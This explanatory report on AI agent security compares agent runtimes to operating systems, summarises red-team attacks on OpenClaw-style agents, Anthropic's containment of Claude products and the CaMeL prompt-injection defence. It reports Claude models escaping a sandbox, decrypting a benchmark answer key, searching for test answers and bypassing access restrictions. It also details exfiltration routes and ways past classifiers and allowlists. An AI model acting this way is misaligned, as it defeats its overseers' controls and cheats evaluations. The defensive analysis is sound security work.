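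The first row is there because people make mistakes. If an employee falls for a phishing email and installs malware, a well-designed operating system still protects itself and other people's accounts. Pirch and colleagues want the same protection when an injection manipulates the model.

The second row describes how agents ought to work more than how they do. A processor keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory, so a program cannot rewrite the rules that confine it. But in many OpenClaw-style agents, the runtime, the tools and the memory files share one trust domain, so a command the model requests may be able to change the runtime's code or settings.

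Tools are also only loosely comparable to system calls. On most computers, almost every attempt to read a file goes through the same system call, which makes that call a good place for a check. An agent may have several tools and shell commands that can read the same file, and a skill can replace a trusted tool with its own version. Pirch and colleagues recommend locking the list of tools so that skills cannot change it, and checking the arguments of each call.

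Skills resemble programs because the owner installs them for particular jobs. A weather skill, like a weather app on a phone, has no reason to read email. The context resembles working memory because it holds whatever the agent is currently using. The saved files resemble a disk because they survive a restart and affect what the agent does later.

The gateway receives messages from apps such as Telegram. Descriptions of operating systems usually leave this function implicit, but it is important for an agent because an incoming message can trigger a series of actions.

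### A user or a process

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to an untrusted process rather than an untrusted user. Both comparisons treat the model as untrusted, but they draw attention to different victims. Wang and Zheng (2026) also work at the level of processes in *Sandlock*, which presents a Linux sandbox for the commands and scripts that agents run.

An operating system protects users from one another, but it lets each user delete their own files and write to anyone. If the expense assistant's model is treated as a user with its own account, the obvious questions are what that account can access and whether it can interfere with other accounts. The account already has access to the employee's mailbox, so separating it from other accounts does little to protect the mailbox.

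A process works on somebody's behalf and can have fewer rights than that person. Janus, for example, gave the document converter a small part of its user's access. Thinking of the model as a process therefore leads more directly to protecting the employee from the assistant and to changing permissions with the task.

Comparing the agent to a user suits an assistant that runs all day, remembers things and chooses among many programs. It also suits an agent that several people share, where one person's data must stay hidden from the others. But it awkwardly makes the employee more like an administrator than a user. Pirch and colleagues do not apply the comparison rigidly, since they also propose isolating each tool call as if it were a process.

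*SafeClawBench*, a test for the same family of agents, describes them as "a second operating system" inside the user's environment. The computer's own operating system has little information about what happens inside this second one. It can detect a program reading a file and opening a network connection, but not whose request led to either action.

### The four agents and their protections

Pirch and colleagues divided OpenClaw-style agents into four categories and took the project with the most GitHub stars in each.

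OpenClaw is the original design. IronClaw is a reimplementation that puts security ahead of features. Its core is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and it runs some tools in sandboxes based on WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation. Nanobot is a minimal version whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, whereas OpenClaw's whole codebase has more than 430,000 according to ClawBeat. NemoClaw, from the chip company NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw's unmodified code inside a container with extra controls.

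The team checked each agent for nine protections used in operating systems, seven of which are in the table. "Partial" means a protection covers only some possible attacks or needs extra configuration.

| Protection | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation between tools, skills and users | None | None | None | None |
| Sandbox | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
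| Permissions for tools and skills | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| Network filtering | None | Partial | None | Full |
| Hardening through the programming language | None | Partial | None | None |
| Protected logs | None | None | None | Partial |
| Separation of data from instructions | None | Partial | None | Partial |

The other two protections are a small trusted core, which is Nanobot's main strength, and a fixed interface to the computer. NemoClaw partly provides the second by limiting which paths the agent can use, but a skill can still register new tools or redirect existing ones.

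Defenses rated "partial" can still leave large gaps. IronClaw's sandbox covers tools that the runtime calls directly, but not those it reaches through MCP servers. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default. OpenClaw's is also off by default, and the developer of the rival project NanoClaw says most users never turn it on.

### Sixteen attacks

The team installed each agent in its own virtual machine and restored the machine to a saved state before every test. A monitor attached to the machine's kernel recorded what the agent and its child processes did. As in AgentDojo, the team judged success by what happened rather than by the agent's reply. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

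The attacker could be someone who sends the agent messages or who wrote a skill that the agent installs. The main tests used Qwen3.5-122B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded.

| Protection that the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface for tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
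| Isolation between tools, skills and users | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network and message filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logging | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Every attack worked against OpenClaw, even though its developers had written a threat model and some security rules. Pirch and colleagues blame its immature code as well as its many features. For example, OpenClaw's security audit was supposed to flag a dangerous type of command in skills, but it missed most ways of writing that command.

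They attribute IronClaw's better result to its attention to security and its fewer features, which meant that four of the attacks did not apply. But Nanobot also had only seven failures, and more of the attacks applied to it. One reason may be that the team switched on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation recommends, but tested OpenClaw with its sandbox off. The totals therefore compare the agents in their recommended set-ups rather than showing how secure each design can be.

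NemoClaw is the most useful case for the sandbox analogy because it runs OpenClaw itself inside a sandbox. This outer layer stopped five attacks that worked on OpenClaw alone: changing the agent's code, changing its settings, reading stored credentials, reading environment variables, and fetching an arbitrary web page. A separate set of five attacks, on the isolation between tools, skills and users, all still worked because they took place inside the sandbox.

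NVIDIA (2026) says that even an agent under an attacker's control cannot relax NemoClaw's policy, and the failed attack on its settings supports this. The policy locks the configuration directory and blocks unapproved network destinations. It does not stop the agent from giving one user another user's secret.

Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. In one, someone who could message the agent got private data from another person's session. In the other, the agent sent an unsolicited message to a third person. The agents' designers had assumed that an agent would only reply to people who wrote to it, but nothing enforced this.

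### How much depended on the model

The team repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. It concluded that the choice of model had a negligible effect on a substantial share of the attacks, and that the weaknesses lie in the architecture.

The results for IronClaw fit that conclusion. Seven attacks worked when the agent used Qwen, and six of those also worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the seventh, GPT-5.5 retrieved another user's secret but returned it only in redacted form.

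OpenClaw's results varied far more. All 16 attacks worked with Qwen, but only 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. A user who switched from Qwen to GPT-5.5 would have avoided most of these attacks without changing OpenClaw.

That protection may not last against a more persistent attacker. To save money, the team did not rework the attacks on OpenClaw for each new model. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong against attacks that were not designed for them. On IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro at first refused to reveal another user's secret, but a simple prompt injection got past the refusal. The figures for the stronger models are therefore best read as the minimum an attacker could achieve.

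### One context for everything

None of the four agents separates trusted from untrusted material inside the model's context. An ordinary computer keeps programs separate even when they work on the same job. If a script runs three programs in sequence, the third cannot read the first one's memory. It gets only what the earlier programs pass on through a file or a pipe (a channel that carries one program's output to the next). A privileged program can therefore read a protected file and pass on one number from it without exposing the rest.

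An agent's tool results all go into one message list, so the stranger's email can influence how the expense assistant uses the hotel's invoice, and private details from the invoice can end up in the form. Running each tool in a separate sandbox does not prevent this, because the runtime collects the results and gives them all to the model.

IronClaw gets partial credit for separating data from instructions because it tries to detect injected instructions. Detection may remove some hostile text, but the model processes whatever gets through in the same way as everything else in the context.

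When the context becomes too long, the agent replaces some of the material in it with a summary. This is meant to save space, not to separate sources. It can make an attack last longer, because false information may enter the summary and then the agent's saved memory.

Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context containing only the data it needs, with defined inputs and outputs. The runtime could also label each piece of text with its origin. An agent that serves several people would need a separate session and workspace for each. The team considers all this feasible but found no agent that does it.

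Wang and Zheng explain why one ordinary sandbox cannot secure an agent. Prompt injection becomes dangerous when the same context can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Legitimate tasks often need all three, so a sandbox that removed one would also block those tasks.

They split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage reads the untrusted content without network access. Another has network access but receives only what the first sends through a pipe. Linux enforces the limits on each stage, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. Starting a process in Sandlock takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for a Docker container on the same machine. The difference matters when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute.

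For the expense assistant, the first stage could extract the amount, date and supplier from each receipt, and the second could submit the claim. The stranger's instructions would then reach only a stage that cannot send anything. A forged amount would still pass through the pipe, because it looks like any other amount. The runtime would also have to use a separate model context for each stage. If it copied the full output of both stages into one message list, it would undo the sandboxes' separation.

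### Which protections carry over

Sandboxes and network filters transfer to agents with little change. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran OpenClaw and two similar agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, along with their models, web browsers and chat server. They also built a browser from unvetted source code inside a sandbox, in case the code was malicious. The set-up was a demonstration, and they warn against using its relaxed login settings in practice.

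During the demonstration, OpenClaw took a screenshot of a website but could not display it in its interface, so it uploaded the picture to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. The upload did no harm because the web page was public, and nothing had escaped from the sandbox. If the screenshot had shown the employee's inbox, the same upload would have leaked data without any attacker being involved. A filter that allowed only approved destinations could have blocked the upload.

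Memory-safe languages and small cores also carry over from operating systems to agents. A small core helps only if the parts moved out of it lose their privileges, since otherwise the same privileges are spread over more files.

Other protections need adapting. Network filters for agents have to check more than web addresses, because an approved messaging service can deliver data to an attacker's account as easily as to a colleague's. Logs should be append-only so that a compromised agent cannot delete the record of its actions, and access to them should be limited because they contain private conversations. Skills could declare the permissions they need in advance, as phone apps do, though people who see too many requests tend to approve them all. Process isolation needs the most work, because it has to apply to the model's context as well as to running programs.

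Pirch and colleagues also say that some agent capabilities remain insecure by design. The clearest example is reading outside text and acting on it in the same context, because models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. The researchers recommend keeping defences against prompt injection without treating them as a security boundary, and putting the real checks outside the model.

### Limits and later fixes

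The study recorded only whether each attack ever worked, so its results are not success rates. It tested each agent through one messaging channel, mostly with default settings, and left out attacks on the agents' web interfaces. The team chose direct attacks over complex ones, so an agent that withstood all 16 attacks could still be insecure.

OpenClaw's developers could object to the choice of attacker. By the project's own account of its security, each agent is meant for one trusted person, and anyone else who can use it shares its access by design. On that account, companies should give each group of people who trust one another a separate agent with its own credentials. Eleven of the 16 attacks came from someone messaging the agent, and the developers could argue that many of these show only what happens when an owner gives the wrong person access. The other five came from malicious skills,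 which can also harm an owner who never shares the agent.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents. The project also objected that they had disabled the guardrails and then presented the results as normal behaviour. That objection does not apply to Pirch and colleagues, who tested OpenClaw with its default settings.

They tested a version from April 2026 and reported the weaknesses to the developers of all four agents. OpenClaw has changed considerably since then. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). By version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw's developers had fixed those that needed action.

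Several of the flaws were failures of complete mediation, which would have been familiar to designers of operating systems. Permissions got lost between the steps of a long request, and OpenClaw sometimes checked one resource and then used another. Some long-running tasks also kept their access after the owner had revoked it.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code and a store for passwords and keys. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, says that the sandbox is off by default and the store does not encrypt what it saves on disk. The release also introduced cloud sessions that let several people share one agent and its context. Sharing an agent fits less well with a design for one trusted person, and it makes the lack of isolation between users more important.

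## How Anthropic contains Claude in three products

Two of the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues attacked leave their sandboxes off by default. Anthropic sells agents to companies and the general public, and in May 2026 it published an account of how it confines them. Willison (2026), who often complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, called the account fantastic. Nearly all its figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check the usage data. The account describes several embarrassing failures, which is some reason to trust it, but Anthropic chose which ones to include.

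Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which the company calls the blast radius. Better training and safeguards reduce the likelihood, but the potential damage grows as people give agents more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. An agent that fails a tenth as often but can do 20 times the damage is twice as risky on average, so Anthropic put most of its engineering effort into limiting the damage.

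### Three sources of risk and three places to defend

Anthropic classifies harm as coming from user misuse, model misbehaviour or external attackers. User misuse includes carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it or telling the agent to skip an annoying check. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. External attackers can use prompt injection or attack the agent runtime by conventional means.

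Misbehaviour isn't necessarily less of a problem in more capable models. Weaker models misread situations and make obvious mistakes, but stronger ones are better at finding ways around restrictions. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds later examples from October, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

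Developers can defend the environment the agent runs in, the model itself, and the outside content it reads. Defences in the environment work against all three sources of risk. If the expense assistant's sandbox never contains the password to the accounting system, the password can't leak from there through a careless employee, a stranger's email or a workaround the model finds. Anthropic therefore recommends designing the environment first and using training and classifiers to steer the model within it.

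Anthropic draws the boundary in a different place in each of the three products. The table shows the designs as described in the May account, with Claude Code's sandbox switched on and Cowork in its original form.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The developer's own computer, in a sandbox built into the operating system | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
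| What the agent can change | Files in the container | The project folder | The folders the user has shared |
| Who must understand commands | Nobody | The developer | Nobody |
| Main cost | No access to the user's files and no lasting workspace | Relies on the user's attention | Starting and running a second operating system |

### A container for claude.ai

Claude.ai is best known as a chat service, but it can also write and run code. The code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer, and the container's file system lasts only for the session.

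This resembles the Janus document converter, since the code needs little access and the system discards its files afterwards. The main worry is that one customer's code might reach another customer's data or Anthropic's infrastructure, a problem that companies renting out computers have faced for decades. Before launch, Anthropic's team focused on the parts it had built around gVisor, such as network configuration and how internal services identify each other, because attackers had been testing gVisor itself for years.

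The container is of limited use to someone whose work is on their own computer. A developer wants an agent to edit an existing project, run its tests and install software. The other two products are for this kind of work.

### Claude Code and approval fatigue

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because developers can read commands and know which ones delete things.

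Within weeks the company noticed approval fatigue, in which people who see many permission requests stop paying attention to each one. Users approved about 93% of the requests. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve most of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence. By August the approval rate was 97%, yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when a request seemed worth reading. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate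 was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, who might have been more careful. But many developers avoid at least some permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

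### The operating-system sandbox

Anthropic first responded by adding a sandbox that made many permission requests unnecessary. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, two tools for restricting what a process can do. Commands inside it can read files and write in the project folder, but have no network access by default. Because the operating system enforces these limits, Claude can run commands in the sandbox without asking.

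Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. Fewer requests might help people read the remaining ones, but the tester study suggests that attention was already poor early in a session.

The current sandbox has large gaps unless someone configures it. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the sandbox is off by default, does not run on native Windows and covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Local tool servers and hooks (commands that a project sets to run automatically at certain points) run with the user's full access. By default, a sandboxed command can read most files on the computer, including those where developers keep login credentials.

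Unlike Janus, Claude Code splits its checks between two systems. A rule that stops shell commands from reading a file does not apply to Claude's own file-reading tool, so the owner has to write the restriction twice.

Programs outside the sandbox can undermine it even if the agent never runs them. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Pillar Security got around the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity in July 2026. This worked because trusted programs outside the sandboxes acted on files the agents had written.

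Claude Code had an earlier, related problem at start-up. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which the program read and acted on the project's contents before the developer had answered. In one case, a project's settings could make an attacker's command run immediately. These were failures of complete mediation. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the answer before processing the project's settings.

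### Auto mode as a substitute for the user

Anthropic's other response was auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with a classifier. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because developers can usually undo those edits with version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and actions elsewhere on the computer, unless the user has set a narrow rule allowing them.

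The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about the actions that the first flagged. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the second reduced that to 0.4%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' results. If the expense assistant used auto mode, the classifier would receive the employee's request for the Lisbon receipts, then a tool call to forward months of correspondence to an unknown address. It would not receive the stranger's email or Claude's explanation, so neither could influence it directly. But without the tool results, it is sometimes impossible to determine whether Claude found a value, such as the name of a job to cancel, or made it up.

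When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

Anthropic reported in May that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. The figure comes from 52 actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so about nine got through. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

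In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For example, it might treat a request for Claude to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

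The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and improvements to the classifier lowered its miss rate from 12% to 7%. These figures and the 81% from the outside stress test all depend on the actions the testers chose, so none of them is a general miss rate for auto mode.

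Repeated attempts can also raise the chance that a harmful action gets past the classifier. Suppose an agent pursues the same harmful result by three different routes, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Anthropic tries to avoid this by instructing Claude not to work around a block, but Claude may not follow the instruction.

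In the tester study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have added little, stopping 89.6% of the commands (943) compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and about 15% of those it caught, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to spot.

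Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Another model also graded the harm.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on three subscription plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

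Anthropic's engineers had called auto mode one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", although they also intended it for use where no sandbox was available. Auto mode is on by default and the sandbox is off, so a developer who changes nothing relies mainly on a classifier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against this arrangement because another language model makes the security decision. Auto mode is probably safer than a person who approves everything. Anthropic's tests make that comparison, but they do not compare auto mode with a well-configured sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

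### A virtual machine for Cowork

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work, which would include the expense assistant's job. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that more than 90% of Cowork use is not software development. Cowork's users can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval.

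The first version of Cowork ran everything inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Only the folder the user chose to share and Claude's settings folder were visible inside it. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's own password store. For shared folders, Cowork offers read-only access, full access, and a mode that lets the agent change files but not delete them.

A hijacked agent could still ruin the shared folder, but Anthropic designed the virtual machine so that the agent could reach nothing else until the user connected other services. The hypervisor enforces some of the isolation from outside the machine's kernel, so that part would hold even if the agent gained full control of the machine.

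In the original Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the machine, and no outside process could grant exceptions. Claude Code, by contrast, has a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides which commands to confine, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can lead it to run a command unconfined.

### Why the agent loop moved

This arrangement made Cowork unreliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not start either, and the user had nothing to help them find the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude could then respond when the virtual machine failed and help repair it.

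Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the machine. They had been hard to audit there, updates to the machine could break them, and some needed to work with databases on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs, and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow.

Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs. It is less obvious that the impact is minimal for the agent's other actions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the loop in a local session reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages directly from the user's computer. The app's permission system limits these actions, so it has become part of the trusted computing base. A mistake in it could expose files that the virtual machine would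 have kept out of reach before the move.

In July 2026, external researchers reported that Cowork could access files on a Mac outside its virtual machine, and Anthropic partially mitigated the problem (Fadilpašić, 2026, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*).

The local machine had other drawbacks. According to Felix Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic and is quoted in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), users disliked that it took up disk space, drained their batteries and slowed their computers, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

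On 6 October, Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on its individual plans to its own servers. The loop and the code again share one sandbox, which the company creates for each session and destroys afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, when a task needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app supplies a copy, but only if the app is open and the user has connected the folder containing the file. Users on these plans cannot switch new Cowork tasks back to their own computers.

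The move makes Cowork's setup more like the claude.ai container. A breakout would now threaten Anthropic's infrastructure first, instead of the employee's laptop. But any local file the agent opens now goes to Anthropic's servers, and some companies may not want to send payroll records or contracts there.

### Data that left through an approved address

Anthropic considers two leaks among its most instructive failures. In one, the February phishing exercise, Claude Code sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate applies only to that prompt, not to phishing in general.

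Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have helped, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the connection. Claude Code's sandbox can do both, but by default it leaves the credential files readable and relies on network limits to prevent the credentials from being sent out.

After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that several internal agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked the prompt up.

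The other leak, which an outside party disclosed to Anthropic, got past egress control that was working as designed. Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to addresses on an allowlist, which included Anthropic's own programming interface because Cowork needed it to function. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. A proxy checked the destination and allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list.

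The same address served both Cowork's normal traffic and a file-storage service open to any Anthropic customer. The engineers had treated the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, and the proxy checked only whether an address was on it. But an allowed domain "grants access to every function reachable through it", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

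This is Lampson's confinement problem on a larger scale. The attacker did not need a covert channel, because Cowork could send whole files over a connection it needed for its work.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect requests to the company's interface. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Cowork gave that machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

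The fix covers only one address, but any file-sharing or code-hosting site that a company lets its agents use poses the same problem if an attacker can open an account there. A filter would have to identify which account each request concerns, and a new feature on the site could let the agent do more without any change to the allowlist. For the expense assistant, the safest rule would allow it only to submit claims to the company's own account with the accounting service.

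Auto mode now makes some of these distinctions by checking whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. In one incident at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. No attacker was involved, and an egress rule that allowed the code-sharing site would have let the report through.

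Anthropic also concludes from the allowlist failure that developers should be wary of security components they build themselves. gVisor and the hypervisors held up, while the company's own proxy failed. The long history of attacks on the standard components may explain the difference, but the evidence is a handful of cases from one company. It also shows only where a flaw appeared, since even a perfect hypervisor would not have stopped an upload that the policy allowed.

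### Activity that security software could not see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic showed Cowork to corporate security teams, they asked why this software could not inspect the agent's activity. The virtual machine that confined the agent also kept the security software out, so all of the agent's work appeared as one opaque process.

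Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs, which it acknowledges is different from live monitoring. Moving Cowork to the cloud did not restore customers' visibility into the agent's work, because that work no longer happens on a computer their software can monitor. A company that uses Cowork therefore has to rely partly on Anthropic's records to find out what the agent did.

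Even complete logs may not reveal an attack. If the stranger's email persuades an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log records a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this slows the agent down and misses some attacks.

### Content from tools that the owner trusts

In one of Anthropic's examples, a connector to GitHub passes every check for malware and then loads a poisoned document into the model's context. Auditing the connector's code reduces the risk of malicious software but does not protect against the poisoned document.

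Tools that run on the user's own computer are easier to audit than remote ones, because the user can read the code and stay on one version. The operator of a remote tool can change how the tool behaves after the user has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and recommends trying any others with fake data first.

Limiting what a tool can do helps in both cases. An agent that can only read a database is safer to deploy widely than one that can also change it, whatever text the database contains.

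Another option, similar to the stages in Sandlock, is to have a separate agent read the untrusted material and pass only structured facts to the main agent. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts those facts more because they came from another agent.

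## CaMeL: separating the plan from the data it handles

CaMeL takes the idea of a separate reader further. The model that decides what to do never receives the extracted facts, so it cannot rely too heavily on them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented the design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. CaMeL tries to make an agent more like an ordinary program, with steps that someone could read before it runs and inputs that cannot add new steps.

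### Two models and a controller

The idea started with Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model can use tools but reads only trusted input, mainly the user's requests. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the designer assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between the two models.

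If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name and requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display $VAR2, without having read the email or the summary. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's output only when it is a choice from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check the answer and a category name leaves no room for an instruction.

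Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it does not protect users who are tricked into pasting hostile text. The DeepMind team found another weakness. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has altered the notes, the agent follows the plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

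### A program written before the data arrives

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write a complete program from the user's request. The program is in a restricted form of Python, which most models write well (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something extracted from text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a format the program specifies, such as an email address.

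The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. A policy for sending email might allow known recipients and prompt the user about any others. CaMeL's tags supply much of the information missing from Hardy's compiler, which had no way to indicate whose authority lay behind a file name.

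For the Lisbon request, the privileged model might write something like this:

```
emails = search_email("receipt Lisbon", dates=last_week)
items = []
for email in emails:
    item = ask_quarantined("Find supplier, date, amount",
                           email, format=Receipt)
    items.append(item)
submit_claim(items)
```

The search returns four emails, including the stranger's fake invoice with its instruction to forward the employee's correspondence. The quarantined model reads the instruction and may well follow it, but it cannot call the mail tool, and the program has no step that forwards anything. However the stranger words the email, it can only make the model return a false supplier, date or amount, or a wrongly formatted answer that makes the program fail.

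CaMeL protects the correspondence better than the expense budget, because the false invoice can still end up in the claim. The interpreter tags both its amount and the hotel's as untrusted, since both emails came from outside the company. A policy that refused untrusted amounts would block the genuine claim, while one that accepted them would leave the employee or the finance department to notice the extra invoice.

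### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can make only the tool calls allowed by a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches runs, but cannot add a branch. The policies add protection for the data that goes into each call.

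This holds because the interpreter keeps the tags outside the text, where an email cannot alter them. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that training alone cannot give such a guarantee, because an attacker can imitate any marker inside the text.

False content is the clearest gap, as the fake invoice shows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a related attack in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. In this attack, which they call branch steering, false content sends the program down a branch meant for another situation. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, but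 attacks got past both.

The interpreter has become part of the trusted computing base, and its flaws include three unintended channels of the kind Lampson described. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, so the unchanged value can reveal the secret. They also point out that the interpreter does not track the loop that restarts a failed program. Each attempt reveals a little information through whether the policy blocked it, and repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that a refused request can leak data if an attacker can read its arguments.

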